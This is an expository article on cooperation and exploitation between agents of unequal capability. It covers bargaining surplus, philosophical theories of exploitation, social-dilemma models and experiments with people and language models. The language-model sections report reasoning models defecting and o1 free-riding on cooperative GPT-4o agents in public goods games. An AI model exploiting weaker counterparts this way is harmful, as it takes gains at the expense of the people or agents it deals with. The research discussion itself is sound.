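# Cooperation between agents of unequal capability and the exploitation of weaker parties

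## What cooperation, capability and exploitation mean

Two parties cooperate when they act together in a way that can leave both better off than they would be alone. They are seldom equals. A bank knows more about a loan than the borrower does, and software agents built on large language models (AI systems that learn from text) now negotiate with people and with weaker agents. Economists, game theorists, philosophers and AI researchers study whether greater capability makes everyone better off or lets the more capable party take more from the less capable one, though both can happen in a single deal.

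Capability is how well an agent can pursue its goals in an interaction. It covers how well the agent reasons, plans and persuades, and what resources it controls. The capability gap is the difference in capability between the parties to an interaction. It does not measure how capable they are overall, since two evenly matched novices and two evenly matched grandmasters both have a gap of zero.

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed cooperation as a field of AI research and defined it narrowly as helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. The skills they list are understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments that others can believe, and building institutions. But because joint welfare is a total, it can rise while one party's welfare falls. Dafoe and colleagues also warn that agents can use cooperative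 skills to exclude others, and that some of these skills are close to those used to coerce people.

### Joint surplus and share

Suppose a workshop owns a used lathe that it would sell for $100 or more. A buyer would pay up to $160 if the lathe arrives by Friday, but only $140 if it arrives a week later, because he would have to turn a job away. The workshop's van passes his door on Thursday anyway, so early delivery costs nothing. The joint surplus, meaning the parties' total gain compared with having no agreement, can therefore reach $60.

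Suppose each side sends a weak agent. The two discuss price, never mention the delivery date, and settle on $120 for delivery in a week. Each side gains $20, and neither gets the remaining $20 of possible surplus. Now the workshop replaces its agent with a stronger one, who asks when the buyer needs the machine. The parties then reach a deal that produces the full $60 of surplus. At a price of $145, the workshop gains $45 and the buyer $15, while at $135 the workshop gains $35 and the buyer $25.

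The joint surplus rises by half in both cases, but the buyer's share of it is $5 smaller than before at the higher price and $5 larger at the lower one. If the joint surplus grows from S₀ to S₁ and the weaker side's fraction of it changes from w₀ to w₁, the weaker side gains only if w₁S₁ is greater than w₀S₀. The buyer needs $20 of the $60 to break even, so the stronger agent can take up to two thirds of the surplus before the buyer would have preferred the old, clumsier negotiation.

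If the buyer had also hired a stronger agent, the pair might have found the same $60 and split it 30/30. The change from 20/20 to 30/30 comes from a rise in both agents' capability, while the change from 30/30 to 45/15 comes from the gap between them. An experiment that replaces one weak agent with a strong one changes both the average capability and the gap, so it also needs a strong-against-strong pairing to separate the two effects.

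A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. The 35/25 deal is a Pareto improvement on the old 20/20 deal. The 45/15 deal is a Pareto improvement on having no deal, but not on the 20/20 deal, because one party gets 15 instead of 20. A claim that both sides gained is therefore incomplete without a baseline for comparison.

Three terms describe what a party has without the deal. The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Here the workshop keeps its lathe, the buyer keeps his money, and both gains are zero. An outside option is the best alternative a party can get by leaving the negotiation. If a second buyer offers $130, the workshop has an outside option worth $30 and no reason to accept $120. The security level is the most a party can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In an ordinary sale either party can refuse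 and keep what it has, so the buyer's security level is also zero. It falls below zero if the other side can harm him even when he refuses.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The lathe agents had no reason to hide the delivery date from each other. Cooperation is harder in a social dilemma, where each party does better by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate than if none do. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and cannot make binding promises. The usual payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

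| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets a payoff of 5 by defecting against a cooperator and 3 by cooperating, while against a defector the payoffs are 1 and 0. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. Defecting guarantees a player at least 1, which is the security level. Taking turns at defecting over many rounds would also give them less than steady cooperation, because 5 and 0 average 2.5.

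Game theorists often say that a defector "exploits" a cooperator, and some experiments on language models measure exploitation in this sense. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports ten-round games between identical agents and points out that inequality within a pair follows directly from the players' moves and the payoffs. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both leave no gap between the players, while each one-sided defection adds 5 to the gap under the payoffs above. Equal scores are therefore a poor sign that a pair is doing well, because players who both defect throughout also finish with equal scores, and those scores are low.

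The player who cooperates against a defector is exploited in the sense that she gets 0, which is below her security level. The lathe buyer gets $15, well above his security level, so if the workshop exploits him, it must be in a different sense.

### Unfair advantage

Philosophers mostly define exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001). The encyclopedia also notes a neutral use, in which a chess player exploits a weakness in the opponent's defence and does nothing wrong. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, stays closer to that neutral use and defines exploiting a person as making use of her by taking advantage of a vulnerability. People think this shameful, but it is not unjust by definition.

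Much of the later debate about exploitation responds to the political philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who distinguished harmful from mutually advantageous exploitation. In harmful exploitation, the exploiter gains while the victim loses and gives no valid consent, as in slavery (Wertheimer, 2014, *Exploitation in Clinical Research*). In mutually advantageous exploitation, both sides gain and both consent. His example is a driver whose car is stuck in a snow bank late at night. A passer-by who can pull it out in two minutes offers to do so for $200. The driver is better off paying than spending the night there, but he is worse off than he would be at a fair price, which is why he can be called a victim.

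The definition therefore needs an account of the fair price, and philosophers disagree about what that is. One of the encyclopedia's cases is a counterexample to the obvious standard, an equal split of the surplus. A seller charges a lost hiker in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. If the hiker values his life at $1 million, the deal creates a surplus of about $1 million and the hiker keeps 99.9 per cent of it. By the equal-split standard, the hiker is exploiting the seller. Profiting from the other side's vulnerability cannot be the test either, because, as Wertheimer points out, doctors and plumbers do that in their ordinary work.

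Wertheimer himself proposes using the price the good would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side has an information advantage or is under undue pressure. John Locke had a similar idea in 1661. He argued that if anchors normally sell for £100, a merchant wrongs the captain of a ship in distress by charging him £5,000. The proposal works well for the water seller, because competing sellers would drive the price down. Its two conditions are harder to defend. Getting information takes time and money, and universities sell it without wronging their students. Someone who forgot her lunch is also under a sort of pressure to pay more for a sandwich than she otherwise would, but this is hardly an injustice.

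The economist John Roemer judged exploitation by the distribution of property behind a transaction rather than by the transaction itself. For him, a group is exploited if it would be better off withdrawing from society with a specified set of assets, the rest of society would then be worse off, and the rest dominates it. The result depends on which assets the group may take. Feudal serfs would have been better off leaving with just their own land and labour. To test for what Roemer called capitalist exploitation, the group is assumed to leave with an equal share of all transferable property, and the test for socialist exploitation adds an equal share of skills and talents. He later added the condition that the rest of society must also be worse off if it withdraws with what it owns.

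The domination condition is meant to exclude cases like one Jon Elster imagined, in which members of a puritan group work hard only because they can look down on a lazy group next door. The lazy group would do better with an equal share of the assets and the puritans would do worse, but the two groups never trade, and it seems odd to say that one exploits the other. Roemer conceded, however, that he had no clear account of dominance.

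In the lathe example, whether Roemer's scheme finds exploitation depends on how it treats bargaining skill. If the skill belongs to whoever has it, the workshop's better haggler took nothing that was the buyer's. If the baseline equalises skills too, the capability gap is itself the source of exploitation. Software complicates this further, because the buyer could in principle rent the same agent as the workshop, whereas a human negotiator's talent cannot be transferred.

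### The nonworseness puzzle

After a hurricane hits Louisiana, a man near Washington buys twenty generators, drives them down and sells them for three times what he paid. His neighbour stays at home. Many people will condemn the seller and nobody will think of the neighbour, although only the seller has done anything for the people without electricity.

Wertheimer called the principle behind this discomfort the nonworseness claim. If A has a right not to deal with B at all, then making a deal that benefits both, has the consent of both and harms no third party cannot be morally worse than making no deal. Guzmán and Munger (2019), in *A Theory of Just Market Exchange*, reason that if each side may walk away, neither owes the other a benefit, so it cannot be immoral for them to benefit each other. Zwolinski (2008), in *The Ethics of Price Gouging*, argued that the common moral condemnation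 of price gouging is largely mistaken. In a follow-up, Zwolinski (2009) based its permissibility on the nonworseness claim but allowed that this does not make the gouger virtuous.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most theorists of exploitation doubt the claim. It adds that if gouging and staying at home are morally equivalent, that could mean either that gouging is less wrong than it looks or that staying at home is worse.

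Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, accepts every premise of the argument for the nonworseness claim but rejects its conclusion. If A bakes a cake alone and offers B a slice, B cannot complain that the slice is small, because the cake is A's. If A supplies the oven and flour and B does the baking, the cake belongs to both of them. A was free to choose another baker or none, but that does not make the finished cake his alone. Kates argues that defenders of the nonworseness claim describe wages as "help" that employers "provide", as if the employer had baked the cake alone. An employer may say that there would have been no surplus without him, but the worker can say the same.

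This seems to me the right point to emphasize, because it explains why a right to refuse a deal is not a right to dictate its terms. But the cake analogy gives each baker a claim without determining its size. It also fits an employer and a worker, who make something together, better than it fits the man in the snow bank, who contributes only his need and his money.

According to *Exploitation's Grounding Problem*, an unfair split of the benefits cannot fully explain what is wrong with mutually beneficial exploitation, because morally valid consent makes an otherwise wrongful split permissible. If that is right, critics of a lopsided deal must show that the consent was defective or identify a wrong other than the split.

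Whether third parties should intervene is a separate question. Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, defends the view that an employer may be wrong to offer such a wage even though third parties should let the deal go ahead. Wertheimer treated the question of intervention as empirical. If an employer would pay $5 an hour and the law requires $7.50, the law helps the worker if the employer pays the higher wage and hurts him if the employer hires nobody.

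### A boatman, a haggler and a contented customer

A man is drowning, and the owner of the only boat in reach will pull him out for $100,000. Nearly everyone calls this exploitation, and it also counts as exploitation under the competitive-market test. The nonworseness claim can't be used to defend the boatman, because he has no right to row on and so its first premise fails. On many accounts of coercion, threatening to withhold help that one owes is already coercive, and the boatman who profits by it exploits the man as well. The case is less clear if the man jumped in on purpose, although many would still limit the fee. Judging by price alone can also mislead. Wertheimer imagines a professional who patrols the winter roads for stranded cars, charges the same $200 a rescue, and averages $20 an hour.

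The skilled haggler is the workshop's agent who got $145 for the lathe. The buyer knew what he was buying, could have refused the deal, and bargained less well. Nothing is wrong with this on the chess player's model. Yet Wertheimer's fair price also rules out taking special unfair advantage of the other party's "decision-making capacity", and it is not obvious when a difference in skill amounts to that. Few would object to an agent who haggles a little better than the buyer, but most would object if the buyer were eight years old. None of these accounts specifies where to draw the line between these cases, and an AI agent dealing with an ordinary customer could fall anywhere between them.

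Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *What exploitation is*, asked about 550 professional philosophers and 1,500 members of the public to rate short stories about buying and selling mugs from 0 ("not at all" exploitative) to 100. Unequal gains and monopoly power each raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects. Power that stemmed from an injustice raised the ratings further, while a disrespectful attitude had a much smaller effect. Philosophers and the public largely agreed. A survey of how people use the word "exploitation" cannot settle what is wrong, but it suggests that most people would judge the haggler more harshly if he had the only lathe in town.

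The contented customer buys the lathe for $145 and never learns that she could have had it for $125 by asking. She gained from the deal, agreed to it and is pleased with it. The encyclopedia discusses people in this position, who know enough to refuse any deal that is worse than none but don't know that better terms are available. It suggests that this may justify mild paternalism, since an outsider who steps in might get her terms she would herself prefer. Whether the seller wronged her depends on what she was entitled to know. If he lied about the market, he defrauded her. If he merely knew more, the accounts disagree again, both about whether he wronged her and about whether her consent was good enough to make an unfair price acceptable. Satisfaction is therefore no evidence that a deal was fair, since the customers who do worst may complain the least.

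These cases also show how exploitation differs from coercion, hard bargaining and inequality. Coercion gets something from another party by threats or force. Roughly, a threat makes the other party worse off for refusing, and an offer does not. The water seller made an offer, so exploitation does not require coercion. Hard bargaining is pressing for a large share against someone who can press back or leave, and it becomes exploitation only if the advantage behind it is unfair. Inequality, unlike exploitation, can exist between parties who have no dealings with each other. A deal that follows an injustice is not always exploitative either. A contractor who rebuilds a house after an arson at the normal price profits from the crime without exploiting the owner.

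### Measuring exploitation against a baseline

Experimenters can record prices more easily than motives or entitlements. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), an evaluation of leading language models in negotiation games, warns that exploitable biases and large capability imbalances together create "the conditions for predatory economic dynamics". To test such a claim, researchers have to decide what a non-predatory party would have taken.

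The usual way to measure exploitation is to define a fair division in advance and see how far the stronger party exceeds it. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, does this for language-model agents of different strength in three games. Its baseline for the games about dividing items and negotiating diplomatic accords is the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal. Its baseline for the game about funding shared projects is Lindahl cost sharing, under which each party pays according to what the project is worth to it.

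In its simplest form such an index is (x − f)/S, where x is what the stronger party gained, f is what the baseline would give it, and S is the joint surplus. A positive value means that it took more than its fair part. For the lathe, with the buyer as the weaker side, four defensible baselines give these readings:

| Fair baseline | Buyer's fair gain | Index at 45/15 | Index at 35/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
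| No deal | $0 | −0.25 | −0.42 |
| Price in a hypothetical competitive market, say $150 | $10 | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| What two weak agents agreed | $20 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Equal split | $30 | +0.25 | +0.08 |

The same $145 sale is clear exploitation by the last standard and a bargain for the buyer by the second. Data on what the agents did can't settle which judgment is right, because the standards differ on what the buyer was owed.

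The Nash baseline is the equal split here, because both disagreement gains are zero and each dollar is worth the same to both sides. An index measured from this baseline includes what a stronger agent gains through bargaining, but not the effect of whatever weakened the other side beforehand. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller has to sell her phone after a thief has emptied her hotel room. With time she might get as much as $1,000 for it, but now she would accept $100, and the one buyer she can find would pay up to $200. The Nash solution sets the price at $150. If they trade at that price, the index is exactly zero, because the disagreement point already reflects her desperation.

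An unequal split also doesn't show which party caused it. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) measures each model's share of the surplus separately from how often it closes a deal. As a buyer, OpenAI's o3 kept between 44 and 50 per cent of the surplus whatever the value of the goods. Google's smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash kept 17 per cent when its own limit price was lowest and 30 per cent when it was highest. Both models' figures are averages over the same five opponents, so much of Flash's shortfall from an equal split may come from its own poor play rather than from exploitation. Such play would have cost it money even against an opponent that wasn't trying to exploit it.

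Even the total surplus depends on what the experimenter counts. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied nine models bargaining in a simulated supply chain. Flagship models realised 98.9 per cent of the available surplus, and the lowest tier realised 91.0 per cent. But when the measure included a penalty for each round of bargaining, the same agents fell 33.8 per cent short of the best possible surplus.

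## Social dilemmas between unequal agents

Greater capability could help or hurt cooperation in a social dilemma, because a more capable agent can see both what the parties stand to gain together and how to profit from the other's goodwill. Both effects can occur between equally capable agents that improve together. When one party is much weaker, there is a further problem: it may have so little to give or withhold that the stronger party has no reason to care what it does.

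### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues ran an early test of the common level in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). They trained agents on two simple computer games using reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and comes to favour those that bring reward. In Gathering, two players collect apples, which are worth a point each and grow back after a while. A player can also fire a beam, and a rival hit twice disappears from the game for a time. Firing earns no points, but removing the rival leaves the shooter alone with the apples. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either one touches it, every wolf close by gets a reward, which is larger if both are there.

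Each agent had its own neural network, which learned to estimate each action's long-run reward from what the agent could see. The agents learned only for themselves and treated each other as part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues counted frequent firing in Gathering and lone hunting in Wolfpack as defection. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer.

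The researchers then compared smaller networks with larger ones, which they suggest reading as a difference in cognitive capacity. The larger networks defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that a larger network helps with whichever behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering, aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples in peace, which hardly depends on the other player. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easy, while hunting together takes coordination. They did not test this interpretation separately, and the networks were tiny (two layers of 32 units by default). Still, the results cast doubt on any general claim that smarter agents cooperate more, or less.

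The comparison varied the agents' shared level of capability but never made one agent more capable than another, so it does not show what happens when an agent that can aim meets one that can't.

### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

Researchers have since run similar tests on language models, mostly using public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common project. The experimenter multiplies the total and divides it equally among all members, including those who paid nothing. The multiplier is larger than one but smaller than the number of players, so every contribution makes the group richer overall but the contributor poorer.

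In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. In their public goods game, four players each start with 100 points and either keep or contribute them. Contributions are doubled and split equally among the players, so a player who contributes loses 50 points and gives each of the other three 50. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 per cent of trials when it had to write out 15 reasoning steps first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by 57.7 per cent.

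They then ran the same game and a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with four pairs of models from different companies. The table gives the number of cooperative choices in 100 trials.

| Models (ordinary / reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma, ordinary | Prisoner's dilemma, reasoning | Public goods, ordinary | Public goods, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o / o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
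| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in all eight comparisons, but by very different amounts. Claude with reasoning still cooperated more than 90 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek's V3 hardly cooperated even without reasoning. So the company's training mattered at least as much as whether the model reasoned. The reasoning models were also less willing to pay to punish in some games. When the model watched one player take points from another, GPT-4o paid to punish the taker in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. Punishment results were mixed for DeepSeek and Claude.

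The prompt described the payoffs and added that preferable strategies, trust and future interaction were all uncertain, but it contained no instruction for the model to maximise its own points. A model that treats this prompt as an instruction to win has supplied the goal itself, and a company deploying it would want to know that. A serious objection is that the experiment measures competence, since defecting in a one-shot game with a stranger earns more points whatever the others do, and a good student of game theory would produce the same drop from 96 to 20. However, this objection assumes that the model is supposed to maximise its own points.

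These games also leave out the way capability helped in Wolfpack. A model only has to write "Option A" to cooperate. Carrying out that choice takes no coordination or skill, so extra capability can change only which option the model picks.

Repetition and sanctions make cooperation more likely, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) included both. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and chose how much to contribute to its project, which multiplied contributions by 1.6. In one of the groups, members also received 20 tokens for sanctions. They could spend a token to give another member one token or to take three away. If all seven joined this group and used no sanctions, each would earn 52 tokens a round if they all contributed everything and 40 if they all contributed nothing.

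Meta's Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, slightly more than the average of 18.3 that people contributed in the experiment the design was based on. The other ordinary models averaged between 13.7 and 14.9, and OpenAI's reasoning models between 5.4 (o1-mini) and 12.6 (o3-mini at its high reasoning setting). Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not by itself lead to cooperation and may impair it.

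The paper's figures complicate this. The cleanest comparison is between o3-mini's reasoning-effort settings, because the model stays the same. Its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. But its earnings fell from 43.7 tokens a round to 41.5 and then 37.0, which is less than the agents would have made by all contributing nothing. Punishment probably caused the drop, since the ratio of punishments to rewards rose from 0.22 to 0.88. The high setting, like o1-preview, was run only once because of cost, so the trend is weak evidence, but it suggests that contributions are a poor measure of welfare when agents can also destroy each other's tokens.

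The objection about strangers applies here too, though less strongly. The game was repeated, but the experimenters shuffled the agents' identifiers every round. An agent could respond to the group's past behavior and punish a low contributor immediately, but it couldn't track which agents had contributed little in earlier rounds. All the models in both studies date from 2024 or early 2025, so the numbers are a poor guide to current systems.

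### When the weaker side cannot repay the stronger

In all these games the players had equal resources, and one player's contribution was worth as much as another's. A repeated public goods game with two players can show the effect of unequal capability. In each round player *i* receives an endowment *e*ᵢ. The project multiplies her contribution by her productivity *r*ᵢ, which lies between 1 and 2, and the players split the proceeds equally. Endowment (the resources an agent controls) and productivity (how well it uses them) are both parts of capability.

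If player *i* contributes everything, she gives up *e*ᵢ and gets back *r*ᵢ*e*ᵢ/2, so contributing costs her

a = *e*ᵢ(1 − *r*ᵢ/2)

in every round. If the other player, *j*, contributes everything, player *i* receives

b = *r*ⱼ*e*ⱼ/2.

Mutual cooperation is therefore worth b − a to her per round, compared with both players keeping their endowments.

Now suppose that each player contributes everything until the other fails to, and then never contributes again. Game theorists call this strategy Grim. By withholding once, player *i* saves a today and loses b − a in every later round. How much the later rounds matter depends on the discount factor δ, the weight she gives to the next round relative to this one, which can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round. The later losses add up to (b − a) × δ/(1 − δ). She keeps cooperating if a is no larger than that, which simplifies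 to a ≤ δb, or

δ ≥ *e*ᵢ(2 − *r*ᵢ) / (*r*ⱼ*e*ⱼ).

The condition must hold for both players. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, derive it for any number of players. They also prove that if Grim cannot sustain full cooperation, no other strategy can, so assuming such an unforgiving punishment does not exclude any case where full cooperation is possible.

In the first case, both players have an endowment of 0.5 and a productivity of 1.5, so each needs δ ≥ 0.25/0.75 = 1/3 to sustain full cooperation. Fairly impatient players can therefore cooperate fully, and each ends a round with 0.75 instead of 0.5.

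If the productivities stay the same but one player receives 0.8 and the other 0.2, the poorer player needs only δ ≥ 0.08, so he is willing to cooperate at almost any level of patience. The richer player needs δ ≥ 0.4/0.3 = 1.33, which is impossible because δ cannot exceed 1. She loses 0.20 a round by contributing and gains at most 0.15 from the poorer player's contribution, so he cannot make up for her loss however much she cares about the future. Under full cooperation each would end up with 0.75, less than the 0.8 she can guarantee herself by keeping her endowment.

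In the last case, the endowments stay unequal but the richer player's productivity rises to 1.9. She now loses only 0.04 a round by contributing, because she gets back almost all she puts in, and she gains 0.15 from the poorer player's contribution. She needs δ ≥ 0.27, which is less than the equal players needed, so the inequality in productivity has offset the harm from unequal endowments. Raising the poorer player's productivity to 1.9 instead would not have been enough, because the richer player would still need a δ of 1.05, and δ cannot exceed 1.

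In the second case, the players cannot sustain full cooperation, but they can sustain partial cooperation. If each contributes 0.2, the game is symmetric again, cooperation holds for any δ of at least 1/3, and each player gains 0.1. If the players are very patient, cooperation can also hold with the poorer one contributing all he has and the richer one contributing anything from about 0.07 to 0.6. Her share of the gain falls from nearly all of it at 0.07 to almost none at 0.6. The total gain rises with her contribution, but she prefers to contribute less. A richer agent that could commit itself to a small contribution could therefore hold the poorer one to a small share of the gain, much as extortion strategies do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

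Full cooperation also fails partly because the players split the proceeds equally. If the richer player instead gets 60 per cent, then at endowments of 0.8 and 0.2 and productivities of 1.5, she receives 0.9 under full cooperation and the poorer player receives 0.6. She gains 0.1 over her endowment and he gains 0.4 over his, and the condition for her to keep contributing falls to δ ≥ 0.44. A larger share for the stronger party can therefore make the larger surplus possible, and here the weaker party still receives four fifths of it.

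### Experiments with people

Hauser and colleagues draw two general results from their condition. If one player holds nearly all the endowment, full cooperation always fails. If players differ in productivity, however, full cooperation is easiest to sustain when the more productive player also has more to contribute. For two players the best ratio is

*e*₁/*e*₂ = √[*r*₂(2 − *r*₂) / (*r*₁(2 − *r*₁))].

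With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, the more productive player should hold about 69 per cent of the total.

They tested this on 436 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Of these, 406 completed the game, in 203 pairs. Each pair received a total of 100 tokens a round and played at least 20 rounds, after which the game had a 50 per cent chance of continuing each time. Both players knew each other's endowment and productivity. The last two columns of the table apply the condition above to the five treatments.

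| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | δ needed for full cooperation | Surplus per round if both contribute all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 / 50 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 0.25 | 60 |
| Endowment inequality | 75 / 25 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 0.75 | 60 |
| Productivity inequality | 50 / 50 | 1.9 / 1.3 | 0.37 | 60 |
| Aligned inequality | 75 / 25 | 1.9 / 1.3 | 0.23 | 75 |
| Misaligned inequality | 25 / 75 | 1.9 / 1.3 | impossible | 45 |

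People's behavior largely fit the theory. Aligned inequality produced the highest surplus of the five treatments, and contributions were substantially higher than under misaligned inequality, where cooperation broke down quickly. The pairs also seem to have followed different norms in these two treatments. Under aligned inequality, most of the richer players gave the same proportion of their tokens as the poorer player, although this meant contributing three times as many. Under misaligned inequality, the richer player often matched only the number of tokens.

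If both players contribute everything under aligned inequality, each finishes the round with 87.5 tokens. The weaker player, who started with 25, gains 62.5, and the stronger one gains 12.5. Full cooperation between equals leaves each player with 80 tokens, so the capability gap benefits both players here. But the weaker player owes most of his gain to the experimenter's rule that the pair divide the proceeds equally, which he did not have to negotiate.

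A larger replication supports the main finding. In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) had 550 people play the same five kinds of game in person. Participants contributed about 70 per cent of their endowments under full equality, productivity inequality and aligned inequality. They contributed significantly less under endowment inequality, and least, about 55 per cent, under misaligned inequality. Full cooperation is hardest or impossible to sustain in these last two treatments. But contributions under misaligned inequality stayed fairly stable over time, which fits the point that partial cooperation can survive where full cooperation cannot.

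The benefit disappeared when Wang and colleagues changed how the project paid out. In a second experiment, with 554 people, each player received a fixed reward if the pair's contributions reached a threshold and nothing otherwise. Unequal endowments lowered total payoffs whether or not the richer player was also the more productive one. Many divisions of the burden reach the threshold, so the players have to agree on one, and unequal endowments give them more to disagree about. The richer player may think it fair to contribute equal amounts, while the poorer one may prefer equal proportions of their endowments.

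A group's total earnings can also rise while its weakest member contributes nothing. Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, looked for the best way to divide endowments in larger groups and found that the division with the highest welfare is always more unequal than the one that makes cooperation easiest to sustain. In one example, three players had productivities of 2.7, 1.5 and 1.1. When simulated players learned their strategies by trial and error, the group earned most with endowments of 0.65, 0.35 and zero. The least productive player had nothing to contribute but received a third of the proceeds.

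The other two would do better without him, but they can't exclude him because the group is fixed in the model. Outside the model, people often choose their partners, and according to *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, they choose them by endowment and productivity as well as willingness to cooperate. Wang and colleagues note that more productive people prefer to interact with each other. A weaker party may therefore lose its place in the group even if it cooperates reliably.

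### Mixing stronger and weaker models

Li and Shirado also combined GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 in groups of four, with every mix from no o1 to all o1. Each group played their public goods game for ten rounds, with 100 runs per mix. The models did not know how many rounds there would be, and they learned the others' choices after each round. Repetition weakens the complaint about one-shot games. For four equal players whose contributions are doubled, the condition of Hauser and colleagues requires a δ of only 1/3, so players that expected the game to continue could easily have sustained full cooperation.

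All-GPT-4o groups cooperated almost all the time and earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups cooperated about 20 per cent of the time and averaged 740. These figures appear to be gains over simply keeping the points, and the most a group could gain in ten rounds was 4,000. If so, the o1 groups missed more than four fifths of the possible gain.

In the mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but the group as a whole earned less than a group of only GPT-4o agents would have. In groups with two of each model, GPT-4o began by cooperating 95 per cent of the time and o1 20 per cent. o1 then contributed more and GPT-4o less, and the group's cooperation rate settled below 50 per cent. Li and Shirado conclude that the shrinking total ultimately lowered individual earnings too.

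A cooperator's payoff depends on how many others cooperate. With three cooperators and one free-rider, each cooperator gets 150 points and the free-rider gets 250. The cooperators get 50 less than under full cooperation, but still more than their security level, the 100 points they could guarantee themselves by contributing nothing. With two cooperators and two free-riders, each cooperator gets exactly 100. A lone cooperator gets 50, which is below her security level.

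This is a stronger agent exploiting a weaker one in the game theorist's sense, but o1 did not need greater capability to gain its advantage. In any round of this game, a player who keeps her points finishes exactly 100 points ahead of one who contributes, so o1's lead measures only how much more often it defected. A one-line program that always keeps its points would have beaten GPT-4o in the same way. The two models differ in both reasoning ability and willingness to cooperate, and their earnings directly reflect the difference in willingness to cooperate.

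To isolate the effect of the capability gap, experimenters would need weaker and stronger agents that are equally inclined to cooperate, in a game where skill affects the result. The weaker agent would also need to be able to protect itself. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent suited to dealing with strangers as one that reciprocates with like-minded partners and resists exploitation. GPT-4o did this only partly. It contributed less when o1 free-rode, but it could only withhold contributions from the whole group, which also hurt the other GPT-4o agent.

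## What determines each side's share of a bargain

The experimenters in those public goods games set the split of the proceeds in advance, but the parties to a bargain have to agree on it themselves. When the split is uneven, people tend to say that one side had more bargaining power. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) points out that this explains nothing if it means only that the side won. An exact explanation has to name factors that an observer could check before the talks begin. The main candidates are what each side gets without a deal, how much it fears risk, how long it can wait, what other deals it could get, and what the rules allow. Greater capability improves a side's position on some of these factors more reliably than on others.

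### Nash's solution

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two highly rational people who know each other's preferences and have equal bargaining skill. Each deal has a utility for each person, a number that represents how much they value it and also reflects how they rank gambles. The scale of each person's utility is arbitrary. Nash imposed three conditions on the outcome. The parties never settle on a deal if another would be better for both. If their positions are symmetric, they gain equally. If they would choose a particular deal from a set, they still choose it when some of the other deals become unavailable.

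Only one rule meets these conditions. The parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point (*d*₁, *d*₂):

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂).

The proof begins by rescaling utilities so that both disagreement payoffs are zero and the deal with the largest product is worth 1 to each side. No feasible deal can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because a lottery with a small chance of that deal and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above 1, the maximum. The feasible deals therefore fit inside a symmetric region whose best equal deal is (1, 1). The first two conditions select (1, 1) from that region, and the third means it is still selected when the region is reduced to the feasible deals.

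Now let two sides divide 100 units of money, and suppose that each unit is worth the same to them however many they have. The first side then gets

*x* = (100 + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2.

| Disagreement payoffs (stronger, weaker) | Stronger side gets | Weaker side gets | Each side's gain over disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 40, 0 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| 0, −20 | 60 | 40 | 60 |

In the second row, the stronger side has 40 units even if the talks fail. In the third, it can make the weaker side 20 units worse off than if the two had never met. The last column shows that both sides gain equally in every row, so the stronger side always gets half of the joint surplus. It gets more of the 100 units because the surplus is measured from the outcome if the talks fail, which already favours it.

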